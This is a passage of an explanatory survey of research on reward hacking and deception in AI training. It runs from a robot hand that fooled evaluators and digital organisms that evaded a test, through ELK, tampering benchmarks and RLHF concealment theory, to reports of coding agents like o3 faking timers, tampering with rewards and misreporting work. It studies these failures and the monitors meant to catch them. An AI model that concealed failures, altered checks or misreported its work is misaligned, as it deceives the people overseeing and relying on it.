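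In a flat image, a robot hand in front of an object can appear to be grasping it. Suppose random movement produces this false grasp in 1 of 50 attempts and a real grasp in 1 of 5,000. If evaluators can't tell them apart, the reward function scores them equally, and the robot gets 100 times as many rewarded examples of the false grasp. Once the robot scores well, training also gives it little incentive to try anything else.

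OpenAI acknowledged that the method works only as well as the evaluators' sense of what looks correct. The white lines fixed one weakness after someone had noticed it. In 2024 researchers developed a formal theory of how evaluators with such an incomplete view can reward concealment.

### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

Digital evolution selects programs without human evaluators. Programs copy themselves, or other software copies them, with random changes, and the ones that reproduce fastest or score highest leave the most descendants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of results that surprised the researchers who ran such experiments.

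In one experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent mutations that made them replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

The organisms' replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test no longer measured how fast they replicated elsewhere. Unlike the software that Volkswagen's engineers wrote to recognize an emissions test, this response arose by mutation and spread because only the mutants that had it survived.

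Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept improving, because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

Repeating the test would have caught more of these organisms. If each test is independent, an organism that performs the task half the time has only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. But one that performs it a tenth of the time has about a 59% chance, and still gains a little speed. The fix that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and, without relying on a separate test, eliminated in real time any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

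### The program that deleted the answers

Another account concerns GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. In some experiments, it scored each candidate program by comparing the program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores.

The researchers inspected these programs and found that they were still broken. When one candidate ran, it deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring function then gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. This required no understanding of what the files were for, since any random change that deleted them would have scored perfectly.

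A scorer should treat a missing answer file as an error, and the program under test shouldn't be able to alter that file. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers eventually dealt with the loopholes GenProg exploited by changing the scoring or prohibiting certain behavior.

In both experiments, an implausible improvement led someone to investigate. The same happened when Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some very tall creatures improved the score nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were somersaulting, which swung the block into the air without a jump. Watching revealed the problem here, unlike with the robot hand, where the picture itself was misleading.

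These accounts show that evolutionary selection alone can produce behavior that people would call deceptive in a person. The editors chose the most striking of 90 submissions, so the accounts can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

### The vault and the missing diamond

The people in these cases could discover the problem by looking more closely. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety research organization Alignment Research Center, considers an AI system whose plans are too complicated for people to check. The report uses a thought experiment about a building that protects a diamond.

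The building, called the SmartVault, is full of sensors and machinery that an AI system controls. One part of the system, the predictor, receives the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and another part of the system searches for the actions whose video would get the best rating.

Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or interfere with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. If the videos look the same, they get the same rating, so the search does not favor the safe plan.

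The predictor may still contain the missing information, because it probably has to represent any interference with a camera to predict accurately what the camera will show afterward. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge because the model uses it but does not output it. They proposed adding a second component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

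### Reporting the facts or predicting a person's answer

People can train the reporter only on situations they understand well enough to give the right answers. Two very different reporters would do well in that training. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's information into human terms. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, so its answers differ from the translator's only when that person would be wrong.

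| Situation | Diamond present? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | No | No | No |
| Someone fakes the picture, and people can tell | No | No | No |
| Someone fakes the picture, and people can't tell | No | No | Yes |

The training examples cover only the first three rows, so they can't distinguish the two reporters. Mistakes in the training answers can make training favor the human simulator. If people answer 2 of 100 questions incorrectly because the video misled them, the human simulator matches all 100 answers and the direct translator matches only 98.

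Christiano and colleagues don't predict that models will become human simulators. They say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training on perfect answers. But they wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal for which they could describe a plausible failure. They feared that methods that worked on existing models might fail quickly as models improved, leaving little time to find replacements. The drawback of this standard is that it can reject methods that would work well on the models people actually build.

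### Better answers, and why they may not be enough

One proposal was to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator uses one of them. An observer who checks only a few others will miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer and be penalized. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 will pass, even though it will still be wrong about a plan that relies on physics no human understands.

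AI assistants could help people understand more. However, the predictor may learn some things through training far more efficiently than people and their assistants could through experiments and explanations. They might therefore be unable to understand some interference unless they used much more computing power than it took to train the predictor.

A third proposal was for people to adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. But this model may have no element that corresponds to "diamond". It might instead record what is at every point in space. In that simple case, a translator could search the points for the diamond and report its location, but there might be no obvious way to translate a less familiar model. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding such a translation "ontology identification".

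The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that compares two worlds with identical camera pictures. The diamond is safe in one world, and a thief has taken it in the other. A human simulator answers the same way in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ between the two worlds. That would rule out a simple human simulator, but a reporter could still change its answers for some reason unrelated to the diamond, so it wouldn't necessarily be truthful.

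### Why more cameras may not settle the matter

Extra cameras make ordinary deception harder. If a vault has six cameras, and a failed plan has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving the diamond visible on each one, independently of the others, only one failed plan in a million will look successful on all six.

The system searches for plans that look successful. Suppose a failed plan has an independent one in ten chance of looking successful on each of six cameras. If the system considers 100 million failed plans, about 100 will look successful on all six and rate as highly as plans that work. Two more cameras would reduce the expected number to one, but a search 100 times as large would bring it back to 100. The cameras may also share a weakness, such as a common recorder, in which case the chances aren't independent.

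Christiano and colleagues favored using many independent sensors but didn't want to rely on them, since a sufficiently capable system might defeat them all. They also thought it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

Developers could hold some cameras back from training and use them only as a check. This works as long as the system can't predict what those cameras will show. A capable system might notice them, or infer their positions from how its operators reacted in the past.

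### Four datasets for detecting tampering

Even so, an observer who has several measurements can compare them. An attempt to falsify all of them may succeed with only some, and the resulting disagreement is a clue. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether software could learn from such clues.

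Each example in their four datasets consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and the true outcome, which the detection methods don't receive during training. When every measurement indicates success, the example is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it didn't. The methods aim to tell the two apart.

The examples are also divided into trusted and untrusted groups. Trusted examples are simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are correct. Untrusted examples are more varied and harder to understand, and some contain tampering. This split imitates a training process in which a developer first trains an AI system to copy people, whose actions are easy to follow, and then trains it on rewards until its actions become hard to interpret.

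| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness and printed description | 25,000 | 20% | 8% |
| Generated stories | An AI reaches its profit target | Bank's website, call to the bank and transactions | 3,825 | 11% | 13% |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten text | 5,313 | 25% | 2% |
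| Function correctness | A short program is correct | 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% |

The diamond dataset consists of small computer programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a simulated vault. In a fake positive, the diamond is gone, but substitute objects or altered checks still produce the expected readings. The researchers generated the programs from 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones, and made eight variants of the dataset.

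The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories, which were about AI systems that had to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It then predicted what an auditor in each story would find and judged separately whether the money was really in the account. In some untrusted stories, the AI earned money through hacking or forgery, so a detector couldn't just look for suspicious words.

The text dataset is the most contrived. A model rewrites a passage according to a list of conditional instructions, and the question is whether the original passage met the last condition. If it did, the new version should contain positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a movie. Other instructions can add similar features even if the last condition wasn't met.

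In the programming dataset, a function can pass every test and still be wrong. For example, a function that doubles its first input instead of adding its two inputs gives the right results for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted examples are functions of at most four lines.

### How the detectors worked

For most of the methods, Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. They hoped the model would work out whether the outcome had occurred while predicting them. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, might then extract that information.

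They used two simple methods for comparison. The first trained a model only on trusted examples and hoped that it would handle the others correctly. The second used the measurement predictor itself, on the theory that it would be less confident about fake positives. Against these, the researchers tested five further methods:

- A probe trained on the trusted examples looks for the true outcome in the predictor's internal numbers.
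- A probe for evidence of tampering learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree.
- A "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the theory that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on what remains.
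- Exclusion fine-tuning leaves out some untrusted examples when training the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive. This should discourage it from using signs of tampering in that prediction.

The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose a method rates three real positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fake ones at 0.6 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs of one real and one fake positive are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

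### What they detected and what they missed

The third column below gives the AUROC for the separate task of predicting whether all the measurements are positive. This matters because a model that predicts measurements poorly may not have inferred the true outcome.

| Dataset | Model parameters | Predicting measurements | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 350 million | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
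| Generated stories | 1.4 billion | 0.91 | Three probing methods beat the simple ones, and the tampering probe did best |
| Text properties | 7 billion | 0.75 | The tampering and dirtiness probes beat the simple methods |
| Function correctness | 2 billion | 0.80 | No method beat the best simple one |

On the diamond dataset, the tampering probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 and the dirtiness probe 0.91. To work as a detector, a probe also needs a threshold below which it rejects an example. The researchers set one without using the true outcomes, by assuming that the ratings of real and fake positives formed two overlapping bell curves. They aimed to miss 5% of fake positives and missed 3.8% with the tampering probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe.

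Roger and colleagues trained probes on the true outcomes to set an upper limit. In one place they describe the best methods as close to this limit on the diamond dataset, and in another as not close. On the stories, the upper limit was almost perfect and no method came near it. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate fake positives above real ones.

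The failure on computer programs is the most relevant to coding agents. It happened partly because the model predicted test results poorly. But the tampering probe also relies on disagreement between measurements being a sign of tampering. In the diamond dataset it usually is, because innocent actions rarely make the measurements disagree. A function that passes six of eight tests, however, is probably just faulty. The probe therefore learns to recognize ordinary mistakes, which doesn't help it identify a function that passes all eight tests and is still wrong.

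The researchers considered the diamond dataset their least realistic and the programming dataset the closest to a problem that developers would soon face. Their best results came on the diamond dataset, so those results are the least informative about practice. Even the programming dataset was unrealistic in one respect, because the text given to the model included the test cases.

No AI system in these experiments tried to avoid detection, either. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's post about the research, calls the datasets toy versions of the problem for this reason. If developers rewarded an agent for passing a tampering detector, they could end up selecting for tampering that the detector misses, much as Ofria's first test selected for organisms that stopped replicating.

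Asking a capable model whether tampering occurred would have worked on some of the datasets. Roger and colleagues avoided this because they wanted methods for cases that people can't understand. There, they expected a model trained on human writing to answer with what people would believe, as the human simulator does.

### Whether good enough measurements exist

*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* assumes that developers can take several measurements that are reliable unless tampered with. A reader who reviewed the post doubted that such measurements exist for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. The reviewer also found the definition of tampering vague. If tampering can count as exploiting a badly specified goal, it isn't clear in what sense the measurements were robust.

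The researchers argue that, for many tasks, knowing the concrete, short-term results that are easy to measure would prevent most failures of oversight. In their example, an AI system that runs a power plant might buy and resell electricity, or alter the meters, instead of generating power. An operator can measure a plant's output in several ways, so detecting interference with those measurements would help a great deal.

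They concede that the approach covers only short-term results that people can clearly understand, and that good measurements may be expensive. The approach could fail for AI safety research, for instance, if people can recognize good work only once they have a complete solution. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many important tasks resemble running a power plant. Software falls in between, since tests can check what a program does today but are much worse at showing whether it will be easy to maintain in five years.

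When the reviewer wrote, only two papers had cited the work, and the reviewer knew of no paper that used its benchmark datasets directly. Another reader later released a model that predicts the diamond measurements, so that others could repeat the experiments.

Research on a broader problem, weak-to-strong generalization, relied more on ordinary tasks. It tested whether a capable model could learn to give correct answers from a less capable supervisor's imperfect ones. Training the capable model to be confident in its own answers sometimes improved its accuracy, but no technique did so reliably.

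## Why training on an incomplete view can reward concealment, 2024

The robot hand earned good ratings because evaluators couldn't tell that it was only in front of the object. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this kind of mistake mathematically and proved how it affects training. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trained the robot hand on people's comparisons and that companies use to fine-tune chatbots such as ChatGPT. Earlier theory assumed that the people making the comparisons saw everything relevant, but a ChatGPT user who gives an answer a thumbs-up usually hasn't seen the web pages that the model read.

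### What the evaluator sees and believes

The theory describes one attempt at a task as a run, and uses four definitions:

- A state is a complete description of the agent's environment at one moment, including anything the evaluator can't see. A run *s* is a sequence of states.
- The true return G(*s*) is the sum of the rewards for the states in the run, according to what the evaluator actually values.
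- The observation O(*s*) is what reaches the evaluator, such as a log. Different runs can produce the same observation.
- The belief B(*s′* | *o*) is the probability that the evaluator gives to each possible run *s′* after seeing observation *o*.

The return that the evaluator believes the agent achieved is an average over all the runs that could explain the observation, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is:

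G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* | O(*s*)) × G(*s′*)

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. J is a policy's average true return, and J_obs is its average believed return.

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators usually choose the run with the higher believed return, and do so more reliably when the difference is larger. If the difference is *d*, the probability of choosing the better-looking run is 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where β measures the evaluator's consistency. With β = 1 and a difference of 2 points, the probability is 88%. Given enough comparisons, software can infer the 2-point difference from the 88%. But this is a difference in believed return, because evaluators chose based on their beliefs. RLHF therefore favors the policy with the highest J_obs, even if another policy has a higher J.

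### A hidden failure that scores above a visible one

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a piece of software. It can then stop, or it can try to install a second piece in a way that either leaves any failure visible in the log or conceals it.

Suppose the second installation works half the time, and the evaluator considers a hidden failure 1 point worse than a visible one. If the log shows only the first success, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or hidden a failure.

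| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| The second failed visibly | One success and one failure | −4 | −4 |
| The second failed and the agent hid it | One success | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the first | One success | 1 | −2 |

The believed return of −2 is the average of −5 and 1. The hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, yet it scores 2 points above the visible failure.

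An agent that always tries the second installation openly averages (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 points, and the evaluator estimates this correctly. An agent that conceals its failures averages (11 − 5)/2 = 3 points, but the evaluator estimates its average as (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Training on this evaluator's choices therefore rewards concealment, even though the evaluator dislikes it.

A more suspicious evaluator would remove the advantage of hiding failures. If a hidden failure is *r* points worse than a visible one, it still scores higher whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 1, the evaluator would have to believe that more than 83% of logs showing only one success hide a failure. With *r* = 5, more than 50% would be enough. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on the choices of a simulated evaluator, the policies' behavior changed at exactly the predicted threshold.

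### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its believed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the believed one, or zero. Lang and colleagues average each error over a policy's runs and use the averages to define two failures, both relative to a reference policy:

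- A policy exhibits deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
- A policy exhibits overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J.

The concealing agent exhibits deceptive inflation relative to the open one. The evaluator overestimates half of the concealing agent's runs by 3 points, so its average error is 1.5, compared with zero for the open agent. The concealing agent also has a higher J_obs, 4.5 compared with 3.5. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require intent.

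Overjustification is less intuitive, because an agent that corrects an evaluator's low opinion is providing accurate information. The problem is that providing it takes effort away from the task. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor describing last week's work. The advisor ends up better informed, but no time is left to plan the next steps.

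The main theorem connects these failures to RLHF, assuming that the same run always produces the same observation. A policy that is optimal by J_obs but not by J must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is optimal by J but not by J_obs.

The proof is short. For any single run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G, since at most one of the errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

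average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

The policy that RLHF favors has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so the right side of this equation is larger for it. The left side must be larger too, so the policy must have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with the lower J is called overjustification.

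*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in terms of the evaluation error, J_obs − J. An inferior policy can look optimal only if it increases this error by at least as much as it lowers the true return. The concealing agent lowers the true return by 0.5 points and increases the error by 1.5 points.

### Why suspicion isn't a complete remedy

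A very suspicious evaluator can push an agent from deceptive inflation into overjustification. Suppose the second installation has only a 10% chance of working, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log with one success hides a failure. The agent should stop after the first installation, which is truly worth 1 point, but the evaluator would rate that log at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Trying the second installation openly scores 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and trying it with concealment scores −2.86. Training therefore favors an open attempt that will probably fail, so the agent loses an average of 3.5 points of true return to show that it isn't hiding anything.

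If the evaluator knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. An evaluator who knew that the agent always tried the second installation and concealed its failures would know from a log showing only one success that the second installation had failed. The evaluator's believed average would then fall from 4.5 to the true value of 3. Real evaluators don't have this knowledge, and the policy keeps changing during training.

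The incentive to conceal also applies to problems the agent didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, the environment sometimes starts in a bad state, and RLHF favors a policy that hides this even though doing so makes the agent worse at the task.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose as consistently as their model assumes, but expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. The theorem doesn't imply that every incomplete view leads to a bad policy. The policy that looks best is sometimes the best, even if the evaluator overestimates it. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often the two differ in real training.

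### When modeling the evaluator's view helps

Ordinary RLHF treats a rating as a judgment of what happened. If the training software were given information about the evaluator's beliefs, it could instead treat the rating as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues worked out how much such software could learn from unlimited comparisons.

Suppose an agent can install a second program quietly, install it with a long log that the evaluator dislikes, or stop after the first. A quiet success and an early stop produce the same log. If the evaluator finds them equally likely and rates that log at 3.5, the rating establishes only that their returns average 3.5. But the rewards the software has learned from other logs imply that stopping early has a return of 1. A quiet success must therefore have a return of 6, so the feedback determines every return.

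The earlier example has no such solution. If the second installation works, the log is the same whether or not the agent chose the option that would have concealed a failure. Suppose the evaluator considers both options equally likely. The feedback then shows only that the two kinds of success average 11 points. Each is actually worth 11, but the feedback would be the same if success were worth 21 with the concealing option and 1 with the open one. Software that settled on those values would favor concealment even with a perfect model of the evaluator, because it would rate the concealing policy at (21 − 5)/2 = 8 and the open policy at (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5.

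The general result uses two matrices. Γ converts rewards for states into returns for runs, and **B** converts returns for runs into believed returns for observations. The feedback determines the true return up to a constant and an ambiguity, which is the set

ker **B** ∩ im Γ

The ambiguity consists of every change to the returns that different state rewards could produce (im Γ) and that leaves all the believed returns unchanged (ker **B**). If only zero belongs to both sets, no ambiguity remains, and small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

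Lang and colleagues tried this in four variants of the two installation examples, again with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never found the truly best policy. A version that used the evaluator's exact beliefs found it in three of the four variants. It failed in the case in the table above, where ambiguity remains. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful variants, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

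A larger obstacle is that nobody knows an evaluator's exact beliefs, and people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replaced these beliefs with a list of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball, and the degree to which the evaluator thinks each is present. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They suggest adapting large AI models to supply the features, but haven't tested this preliminary proposal.

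Li and colleagues doubt that models of belief can work for agents whose tasks involve free-form language. In their method, a monitor reads the whole run and flags specific suspected deceptions. A verifier checks each one and penalizes the agent for those the evidence supports. In the first installation example, concealment raises the apparent average by 1 point, and half the runs end in a hidden failure. An average penalty above 2 points per hidden failure would therefore remove the advantage. If the monitor caught only one hidden failure in four, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed 8 points.

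Li and colleagues trained the monitor along with the agent so that the monitor could adapt as the agent's behavior changed. In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced deception more than the best alternative did, even when the monitor was less capable than the agent. However, the monitor needs to see more than the evaluator did, because it can't flag the agent for hiding an event that is missing from the transcript.

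### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. Their evaluators could see the model's whole answer but had little time to check it.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to judge the program, and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

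Having people rate the outputs during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automated rewards. For the reading task, these came from two reward models, programs that imitate human ratings. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest available tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

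After training, evaluators approved more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were correct only slightly more often. The last column covers questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
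| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the readers were less accurate than a coin toss. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few careless evaluators can't explain the results. The students also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540.

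The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Faulty programs from the original model usually failed an evaluator's first test, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. As a check, the researchers also trained models on actual correctness, which improved their performance on the tasks and made their mistakes mislead people far less often.

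Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe that reads a model's internal activations, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### A dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented their method as ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) inspected the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without any check against the text.

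Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and giving both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell didn't return. Missing information explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not be the only reason the model learned to mislead.

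Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. That is true of some evaluators, but the 2024 paper didn't mention the cuts, and a company that wanted correct answers would try to avoid them.

The critique covers less of the programming result. The software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment or repeat any of the tests with people. The original measurements remain good evidence that training on a poor stand-in for human judgment can make people worse at spotting mistakes, but weak evidence that this happens in well-run RLHF.

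Part of the same pattern has since appeared in a newer model and a more realistic setup. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker AI judge that saw each problem and the full written solution. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

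Kenton and colleagues next trained the model to act as a critic as well, arguing to the judge that a solution was wrong. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and accuracy no longer declined as training continued. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques, because otherwise the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. The experiment didn't involve human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether people would have accepted the same wrong solutions.

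### From easy gaming to reward tampering

An agent can also gain reward by changing the evidence or the scoring. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues studied whether a language model that learned easy ways to game its rewards would go on to harder ones. The easy ways included flattering the user, and the hardest was reward tampering, in which the model alters the mechanism that determines its reward.

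Training on the easier forms sometimes led to the harder ones. Lang and Forré describe one result in which the model changed a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed the model had completed a checklist. Some models went on to tamper with their reward and, more rarely, to conceal the tampering. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the rate of tampering was below 1% and that standard countermeasures didn't eliminate it.

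A rate this low is easy to miss in testing. If a model tampers in 1 of 1,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of finding no cases. Developers would need about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. A company that ran the same model 100,000 times a day would have about 100 cases daily.

The main objection to the experiment is that its designers made gaming easy to learn. Wen and colleagues point out that the rewards were deliberately flawed in ways that led the model toward known kinds of misbehavior, and that a hidden chain of thought made gaming easier for it. The experiment therefore shows that such behavior can spread from one task to another, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it. Uuk and colleagues reached a similar judgment after reviewing 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for reward hacking (exploiting flaws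 in a reward) as "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of harm. One reason for the rating was that nobody had confirmed that reward hacking spreads this way under natural conditions.

Reward and transcript tampering at OpenAI in July 2026 provided evidence from outside a purpose-built experiment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found in a controlled setting that Qwen models that had learned to cheat on one task also cheated on other programming problems. They cheated less often on the harder set of these problems, probably because cheating successfully was harder there too. In two of the models, cheating began about when true performance stopped improving, and in two others it began as true performance fell.

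## Coding agents that misreport their work, 2025 to summer 2026

Much of the evidence on learned deception comes from small models, simulated robots and purpose-built tasks. In 2025, evaluators reported similar behavior from commercial models during ordinary skill tests, and in 2026 researchers measured it in the daily work of coding agents. Most of these agents interfered with a score or overstated their work but did not alter the transcript, which still contained the evidence.

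### Timing and scoring in METR's 2025 tests

Before OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, METR tested early versions of it. According to OpenAI's summary, METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of all attempts, but the rate varied from task to task. In one task, the agent had to make a calculation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by making the timer record an implausibly short time.

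For work that resembles the timing task, about one run in five is a better estimate than the 1% figure, which on its own might lead a developer to ignore the problem. With only 24 runs, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 40%.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small independent test of o3 on another task from the same benchmark, in which the agent had to shorten a model's training time. The agent avoided the intended work in all 10 runs, and clearer instructions didn't help. When warned that cheating would mean disqualification, it cheated in 3 of 10 runs, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The agent cheated again when the experimenter reworded the task as a colleague's request. An AI judge classified all the runs, but the experimenter had first tested it on only a few examples.

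When a model ignores clearer instructions but responds to a threat, misunderstanding probably doesn't explain its behavior. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from models' chains of thought, which showed that the models knew users wouldn't want this behavior. The report also describes an agent whose code for real software projects often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Test results can therefore overstate the quality of an agent's work even when the agent doesn't cheat.

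Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes a direct test of misreporting. The model takes measurements with one tool and sends them to an auditor with another, so the researchers can compare what it measured with what it reported. Across 24 varied test environments, the average rate of covert actions was 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for the newer GPT-5. A "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 had a rate of 28.36%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains the model.

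### A search through old transcripts at NIST

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. The definition leaves out the model's intent, because a score gained through a loophole is misleading whether or not the agent understood the rules.

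CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI searched transcripts for cheating. Three AI models reviewed each transcript, using a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what to count and what to ignore, the official score, and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence in a suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. Averaging limits the effect of one reviewer's mistake, but it can also discard a real case that only one reviewer noticed. For example, ratings of 9, 1 and 1 average 3.7, which is below the threshold.

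People then checked every case in which cheating appeared to have succeeded. CAISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Consulted newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
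| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

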